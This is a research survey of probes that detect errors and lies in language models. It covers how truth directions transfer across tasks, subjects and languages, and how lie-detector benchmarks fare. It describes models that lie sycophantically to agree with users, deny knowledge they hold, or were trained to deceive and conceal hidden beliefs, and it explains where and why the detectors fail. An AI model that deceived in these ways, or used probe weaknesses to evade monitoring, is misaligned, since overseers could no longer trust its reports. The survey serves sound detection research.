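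A simpler experiment shows how a cue can reverse in this way. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that detects only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because a matching pair makes a negated statement false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

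The choice of neurons is also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each detector with different random seeds, keeping the domain, model and questions the same, the mean overlap between the selected sets was 0.467 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap share about 64, so about a third of each set changes.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that many neurons have closely correlated activity, and that an L1 penalty tends to keep one from each correlated group more or less arbitrarily. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method left out. Two detectors can therefore use different neurons and still detect much the same signal.

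It's also unclear whether the neurons cause errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero, the error rate within a domain changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect in Gemma, but switching the neurons off lowered accuracy on trivia, from 49.6% to 47.2%. If the neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

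### Keeping the task or the subject fixed

Cavus and colleagues also tested transfer among three sets of questions with a similar task. TriviaQA and NQ-Open cover general knowledge and BioASQ covers biomedicine, but all three ask questions and expect an answer in the model's own words. The AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B were:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.811** | 0.868 | 0.721 |
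| BioASQ | 0.626 | **0.969** | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | **0.702** |

All six transfers beat chance, and the gap between the two averages is 0.10, less than half the gap Vaddi and Vaddi found. The BioASQ and NQ-Open detectors shared no neurons, yet each worked to some extent on the other's questions.

Transfer was far from symmetrical. The BioASQ detector was the best in its own domain but the worst outside it, while both other detectors scored higher on BioASQ than on their own questions. Errors on BioASQ seem to be easy to spot. The BioASQ detector may have learned an easy cue that is missing from the other datasets, although Cavus and colleagues didn't identify one. High accuracy in a detector's own domain is therefore a poor guide to which detector will transfer best.

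The BioASQ detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, was also only 0.50 on both of the other datasets, no better than giving every answer the same label. AUROC misses this failure because it doesn't depend on where the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" is set. The scores still carried some information about which answers were better, but the cut-off was useless without recalibration for the new domain.

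Poulis and colleagues instead kept the subject fixed and changed the task. All their factual statements are about the locations of cities. Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and", at least in later layers. They failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training on a two-city version of the counting task gave an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the activations did contain a usable signal.

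In the same model, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on the simple statements about cities. Moving from arithmetic to geography reduced performance much less than moving from statements about where cities are to statements that count them. These probes classify statements the researchers wrote, not the model's own answers, and the counting statements are also longer. Still, these results and those on Gemma suggest that changing the task often hurts performance more than changing the subject.

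### What it means for probe directions to be orthogonal

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied the problem geometrically. They trained linear probes on a model's answers to seven datasets: four of general questions, one of biology questions and two of maths problems. A linear probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and an answer's score depends on how far along that direction its activations lie. The cosine of the angle between two directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ measures how similar they are:

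$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal. Suppose right and wrong answers on the target differ only along $\mathbf{v}$. If the source probe's direction $\mathbf{u}$ is orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$, moving from a wrong answer to a right one doesn't change the probe's score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

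In between, the loss is gradual. Imagine that right and wrong answers form two round clouds with the same normal spread in every direction, and that the best probe has an AUROC of 0.90. A probe with cosine $c$ to that best direction picks up only a fraction $c$ of the distance between the clouds, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\bigl(c\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cosine of 0.7 gives an AUROC of 0.82, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.74 and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.60.

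For Qwen 2.5 7B, Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks. The cosine between TriviaQA and NQ, the dataset behind NQ-Open, was above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for a cosine that may be as high as 0.5. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.2 would indicate something shared.

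Real activations aren't spread equally in all directions, which limits how well the angle can predict transfer. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another geometric measure for predicting transfer.

Training on more tasks did not solve the transfer problem for Azizian and colleagues. A probe they trained on six datasets did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. A detector that routes each answer to one of 16 small networks did no better. They also used labelled answers from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of the six separate probe directions. This also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh dataset, so that probe's direction has a component that no weighted combination of the other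 six can reproduce.

A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven specialised probes, and so did a probe made by adding the specialised probes' weights. Adding the weights works when the probes' directions interfere little with one another. For example, the trivia direction adds roughly the same amount to a maths answer's score whether the answer is right or wrong, so it hardly changes the ranking. One linear probe can therefore cover many tasks, as long as each appears in its training data.

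Researchers disagree somewhat about how far apart two tasks must be before transfer fails. Azizian and colleagues describe BioASQ as isolated from the general question sets, whereas Cavus and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.868 on it after training on trivia. The two teams used different models and read different activations. Whether 0.868 counts as successful transfer also depends on the comparison, since it is good in absolute terms but 0.10 below the score of the detector trained on BioASQ.

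Other kinds of detector may transfer across larger domain gaps. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes one that measures how a model responds to deliberate perturbations. After training on TriviaQA, it averaged about 0.72 on DROP, whose reading questions often need counting or arithmetic. Scores ranged widely, from about 0.61 for a Llama model to 0.85 for a Mistral one.

### Entropy on recall and reasoning questions

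Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It needs no training, so it can't inherit a direction from the wrong task, but it still works better on some questions than on others. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. The models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, and a larger model judged which questions needed complex reasoning. These are the AUROCs for predicting errors:

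| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Maths | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| No complex reasoning needed | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Complex reasoning needed | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors well when a question depends on knowledge and poorly when it depends on reasoning. The direction is consistent across the four models, but the effect is small. Entropy scores 0.10 to 0.18 higher on biology than on maths, but only 0.03 to 0.07 higher on questions that need no complex reasoning than on the rest. Although mistakes by the judging model could have shrunk the second difference, the need for reasoning probably explains only part of the difference between subjects. The choice of model matters about as much as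 the subject, since entropy does as well on maths with Qwen 72B as on biology with Phi-4.

The pattern can reverse when models write out their working. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured entropy over whole answers from Qwen3-14B. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.72 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA, which tests factual questions that invite common misconceptions. The model was often confidently wrong on TruthfulQA, whereas its failed maths solutions contained more hesitation. This makes TruthfulQA an unusually hard test of recall, so the comparison doesn't show that entropy is generally better on reasoning. Solution length also predicted maths errors much better than entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.849, and combining the two gave no improvement over length alone.

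*REWIND* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.746 for mean entropy on nearly 10,000 solutions to harder maths problems by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But written reasoning doesn't always help. On MMLU-Pro, *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2025) got its best result, 0.73, from the entropy of a direct one-token answer, which beat both the entropy of the final answer after written reasoning and the entropy of the whole response.

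Token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, which can be low even when the argument has gone wrong. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that token entropy falls at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. After a model makes an early mistake, each later step may follow from it quite predictably.

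## From true and false facts to lies told to please the user

Some wrong answers come from ignorance, but a model sometimes answers a neutral question correctly and gives a false answer when the user has already stated a different view. Researchers call the false answer a lie if it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. A probe trained on true and false factual statements could catch such lies if models represent every kind of falsehood in much the same way. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether they do.

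### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, which trains a small neural network to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Collin Burns and colleagues did this without labels, by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to about one. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that simple linear probes also worked, and that they transferred to new topics and sentence structures. This suggested that models have a single "truth direction" in activation space that separates true statements from false ones whatever their subject.

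Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negated versions of the statements, and the classifiers failed. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure with two directions instead of one. In their account, the activations for a statement are roughly

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

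where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, while $\mathbf{t}_P$ reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on ordinary statements has no way to tell the two apart, so it learns their sum. If the directions are orthogonal, the truth of a negated statement then changes the probe's score by

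$$\tau\,\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{t}_G\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{t}_P\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The probe classifies negated statements correctly if $\mathbf{t}_G$ is longer than $\mathbf{t}_P$ and labels them backwards if $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels out $\mathbf{t}_P$, and Bürger's team concluded that the remaining direction was universal.

Poulis and colleagues later found that how much each direction explains depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $\mathbf{t}_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $\mathbf{t}_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied, each explained about a third. By layer 16, $\mathbf{t}_G$ explained more, and the share of $\mathbf{t}_P$ was shrinking. This fits their finding that verdicts on negated statements were reversed only in early layers.

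The best layer also depends on the task. Probes recognised true statements about single cities in the early to middle layers, but correct sums and counts only in later ones. Counting became harder for probes once a list had three cities, and a fourth and fifth made little further difference. Arithmetic became harder with each step, and even a probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. A study that tests one layer and uses only simple facts can therefore make a truth direction look more general than it is.

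Other evidence was mixed. Junteng Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Azizian and colleagues, as described above, found nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Josh Ying, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues argue that both sides inferred too much. A probe may fail to transfer because training missed a more general direction that does exist. A probe that transfers well also doesn't rule out other directions that work for only one kind of truth. They hypothesize that models have directions of every degree of generality at once.

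### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The team tested this with five sets of true and false statements:

| Kind of truth | True or acceptable | False or unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
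| Ethical | Calling an honest act "not wrong" | Calling an honest act "wrong" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true claims and their false counterparts for every kind except the ethical one, and the researchers removed poor examples by hand. Each kind had about 1,200 statements in the end. The ethical set came from ETHICS, the dataset that Vaddi and Vaddi also used. For the other four kinds, the user's message was "Please tell me a fact", and the researchers inserted the true or false claim as the model's reply.

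They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and maths questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and treated its answers as its beliefs. Then they repeated each question after an invented biography that presented the user as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. The honest examples use the same biography and question, but the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

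Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in this way only 8.5% of the time. It did so less often when its original answer was correct or confident.

The expectation-inverted set pairs ordinary true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the team labelled the false statements as honest and the true ones as lies.

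Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, so the poor transfer isn't due to a missing signal. A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe.

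An AUROC of 0.28 means that the probe usually gives a false fact a better score than a true one. Its training data labelled true statements as lies, which helps explain the result. Swapping the labels back would turn 0.28 into 0.72, so the probe had partly learned to recognise literal truth. Factual probes score near 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, where a probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0 and one that detected only whether the reply obeyed the prompt would score near 1. This suggests that factual probes detect some mixture of the two, or that neither signal survives the new instruction.

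The same reasoning casts doubt on what the joint probe measures. It ranks true statements as honest in some sets and as dishonest in the expectation-inverted one, so it can't be relying on literal truth alone. A signal for whether the reply follows the prompt could explain both results, because a true statement also follows the instruction "Please tell me a fact". The team did not separate these two explanations.

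Some of the sycophantic answers may be honest mistakes rather than lies. The model stated its belief before it saw the expert's opinion, and it may have treated that opinion as evidence and changed its belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes the statement. By that definition, a truth probe would be right not to flag answers the model had come to believe.

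Ying's team partly addressed this by keeping only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5. When they instead kept only cases where that answer was correct, the results were much the same. A probe trained on sycophantic lies could distinguish them from honest agreement, but it may have learned only to detect whether the user's answer matched the model's earlier one.

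### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

Two probes can point in different directions and still give similar scores, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In Llama-3.3-70B they vary mainly along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. An ordinary cosine treats all the dimensions equally, so the thousands that hardly vary can hide a real similarity. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead uses the Mahalanobis cosine:

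$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{u}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the source probe, $\mathbf{v}$ is a probe trained on the target, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. This matrix gives how much each dimension of the activations varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data.

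Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a variance of 100 in one and 0.01 in the other. The probes $\mathbf{u} = (1, 3)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. But answers differ almost entirely in the first dimension, where the probes agree, so their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998. If one probe works on the target, the other will too.

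Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine, like those Azizian and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share nothing.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of scores within each group. Assume that there are equally many of each and that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. Then

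$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_{\Sigma} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation for the cosine holds when the probe trained on the target separates the groups almost perfectly. Both quantities rise quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

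| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Over most of the range, AUROC rises by a little under 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in cosine. The AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic lies corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.09, so factual probes and sycophancy probes give almost unrelated scores on those lies.

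The relationship held on three models, at several layers of the largest one, and for probes that classify gender or perform other language tasks. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in these cases, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. For probes built from the difference between two group averages, the Mahalanobis cosine explained only 79%. In simulations, the relationship was also weaker when the numbers of true and false examples were unequal.

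Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires activations from the target data and labels to train the target probe. Anyone who has those labels could measure the source probe's AUROC directly. The cosine therefore helps explain a failed transfer, but it can't be used to predict one before the target data have been collected and labelled.

### Erasing directions

The joint probe might detect one feature that all kinds of truth share, or it might just add up several specialised ones, as Azizian and colleagues did with their probes. Ying and Ravfogel's team investigated by removing directions from the activations and training new probes on what remained. To remove a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

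$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

They began with a probe trained on all the datasets, removed its direction, trained another, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test where a model conceals insider trading. Next they removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets. Probes then trained on a single dataset still did well on that dataset but were close to chance on nearly all the others.

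A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to recognise a given category. The team erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Each probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, unless that kind had been erased, but it now transferred to only some of the other kinds. Erasure would have ruined every probe if there were only one truth direction, and would have left transfer among the other kinds unchanged if each kind had only its own direction. A mathematical model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six of the datasets.

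The team also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They added each direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most specialised directions shifted probability towards the right answers, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, whereas the general direction shifted it towards the wrong ones, by 0.07. These changes are small, moving the odds of the right answer by 5 to 7%. One explanation the team offers is that the general direction is a sum of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones influence the output. A sum can still be useful for detecting lies, but there would be less reason to expect it to work on kinds of lie missing from the training data.

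### Sycophantic lies in base and chat models

Factual probes detected sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models. Their AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.59 in the chat version, and from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70B model. Probe directions for facts and sycophancy were also more similar in the base models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* interprets this as evidence that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models flatter users more.

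Even 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector, and in two Qwen models the difference appeared only with much stronger regularisation of the probes. The lies also come from each model's own answers, so the base and chat probes classified different examples. The team trained new probes for every model, so they did not test whether a base model's probe works on its chat version.

Other work makes it doubtful that the separation causes the flattery. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes attention heads that are active in both sycophancy and lying, an overlap already present in a small Qwen base model. Sycophancy fell about tenfold from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which differ only in post-training, but the share of common heads barely changed. In a direct experiment, training on examples that reward disagreement cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52%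 to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, yet the AUROC of probes transferred between sycophancy and lying changed by less than 0.03. Post-training can therefore change how often a model flatters with little effect on how well a probe transfers. This doesn't contradict the difference between base and chat models, because both experiments started with post-trained models.

Even within sycophancy, transfer depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement with a user's factual errors and with a user's opinions. Applying a probe trained on one kind of agreement to the other lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on both kinds restored AUROC to at least its original level.

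A truth probe's score can collapse after post-training even when the model still encodes the difference between true and false. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe scored 0.000 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with rewards to deceive, and at least 0.985 on a version instructed to deceive. A score of exactly 0 means that the probe separated true from false perfectly but got every verdict backwards, so the information was still there. When the researchers matched the two versions for how reliably they deceived, the apparent difference between trained and instructed deception did not hold up. At another position in the text, the probe's verdicts were less reversed on the reward-trained version than on the instructed one.

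### Truth, instructions and obedience

Changing only the prompt can change a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers. Probes trained with differently worded questions about correctness pointed in similar directions, so the exact wording mattered less than whether the prompt asked for a judgement.

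Asking the model for a judgement also improved some transfers. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on two-step sums averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities when the prompt included the question, but transferred poorly without it. Putting random words before the statement shifted the probe directions less than the question did, and did not improve transfer. Probes failed on the harder counting statements with or without instructions.

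von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that probes use in place of truth. They gave three models 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted the role. This is a broad definition, because an actor playing a part isn't usually deceiving anyone.

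In the first test, false answers followed the role's prompt and true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the prompt. In a fairer test, the researchers placed both answers after the role's prompt. They also wrote a test that sets truth against obedience. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

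| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
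| Facts plus questions that demand wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the older probes in the table score a wrong answer that follows instructions higher than a right answer that doesn't. In ordinary training data, a true answer usually also follows instructions and is the answer the model is most likely to give. Training doesn't teach a probe to distinguish these properties unless the data includes examples where they differ.

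The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and the labels depend only on whether the answer is factually correct. This separates truth from obedience, so a perfect score on the obedience test is expected. The score of 0.976 on the roles is better evidence, because none of those roles appeared in training.

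Some of the cues that probes rely on remain unidentified. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the obedience test and on two others, one that set truth against likelihood and one that set truth against a role's private beliefs. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt.

### One lie detector or several

Recent benchmarks test detectors on many kinds of lie at once. The best known is Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers across seven datasets, all generated by the four open models under test, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). In some datasets the model lies because it was told to, and in others it lies to hide wrongdoing or because of special training.

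Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B, each on a single dataset. The average AUROC was 0.983 on a probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers scored below 0.5.

In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama scored 0.12 on this dataset. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, got similar results with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Five types of probe trained on other lies scored between 0.12 and 0.19, while probes trained on part of the dataset itself scored about 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications.

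Al Zami and colleagues found a simpler cue in the wording. In Llama's data, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers claim knowledge. A rule that flags every denial as a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A probe can therefore score very well or very badly depending on how it responds to phrases like "I do not know".

To remove this cue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions built from honest and deceptive roles scored about 0.72, no better than the best random directions. The team also built a "knowledge direction" by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. It did somewhat better, at 0.79. It also worked on Mistral, but it barely beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there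 were only 34 lies to test.

The layer and the cut-off matter as well. A probe trained in the standard way but applied at Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936 on the full set of hazardous-knowledge denials. At the benchmark's usual cut-off, which flags 1% of ordinary replies, it caught none of the 139 lies.

Studies differ on whether training on a mixture of lies helps probes transfer. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and the mixture was not the best choice on any of their four test sets. Ying's joint probe worked on every kind of lie in its test. These results are compatible, because the joint probe had been trained on all of those kinds, while Moustafa and colleagues tested on kinds that were absent from training. When Al Zami and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average AUROC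 was 0.850, which was higher than with a single training dataset but well below that of a probe trained on the target dataset.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes trained on identical facts under honest and dishonest instructions. They trained 2,000 versions on Gemma-2-9B. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

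| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the best of many probes was picked on the test data and may have scored well partly by luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by picking the best probe on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real. It's less clear whether someone could choose the right probe from a description of the lie. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases, though it beat the standard probe in 12.

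Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied training data on their own test of lying under instruction. Median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Specialised probes may help when a developer knows which lies to expect, but the evidence for better general detection is weak.

The largest recent comparison concerns lies that training puts into a model. Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on 31 models that lied because of their prompts, and detection was generally better in more capable models. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One version, for example, believes that the user is female, uses this when translating into French, and denies knowing the user's gender. These are the median results:

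| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The two probes still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but the first probe's cut-off was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. At that cut-off, its labels had little relation to whether the trained models were lying, although an AUROC of 0.75 means a different cut-off would have done better.

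When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the hidden belief about gender, the probe based on instructions and the unrelated-question classifier still did badly. These two methods therefore had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained models probably comes from the training.

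A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies for which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, an advantage the detector would not have with a model whose reasoning concealed that belief.

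## A detector trained in French and tested in five other languages

Translating a question changes nearly all its words but not its answer, so researchers can ask a model the same questions in several languages while keeping the subject and task fixed. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on a model's answers in French, then tested it on answers in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese without further training.

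### A probe that weights every layer

Many probes read a single layer, which someone has to choose. This one learns how much to use each layer. It has one adjustable number $w_\ell$ for each of the model's $L$ layers. It converts these numbers into weights that add up to one and averages the activations with those weights:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{w_k}}, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\,\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$$

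The score is then $\sigma(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$, as before.

In a three-layer model with $w = (0, 1, 0)$, the middle layer would get 58% of the weight and the other two 21% each. Averaging across layers makes sense because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a given dimension keeps roughly the same meaning throughout the model.

One version of the probe reads the last token of the question, before the model has answered, and the other reads the last token of the answer.

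The questions came from two datasets with parallel translations. MKQA supplied up to 5,237 factual questions per language. Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions, supplied 4,215 that still made sense without their multiple-choice options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answered the questions in a few words.

Training in French let the team test the probe on Spanish, which is closely related to French, and on English, which is less closely related but dominates most models' training data. They also trained a probe of the same design in each target language. The gap between that probe's results and the French probe's is the performance lost in transfer.

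### Ranking across languages

These are the AUROCs of the French-trained probe that reads the end of the answer. The difference from a probe trained in the target language is in brackets:

| Test language | Qwen, MKQA | Qwen, Global-MMLU | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.74 (−0.03) | 0.77 (−0.04) | 0.78 (0.00) |
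| English | 0.70 (−0.08) | 0.72 (−0.04) | 0.76 (−0.02) | 0.75 (−0.02) |
| Polish | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.75 (−0.04) | 0.74 (−0.05) | 0.77 (+0.01) |
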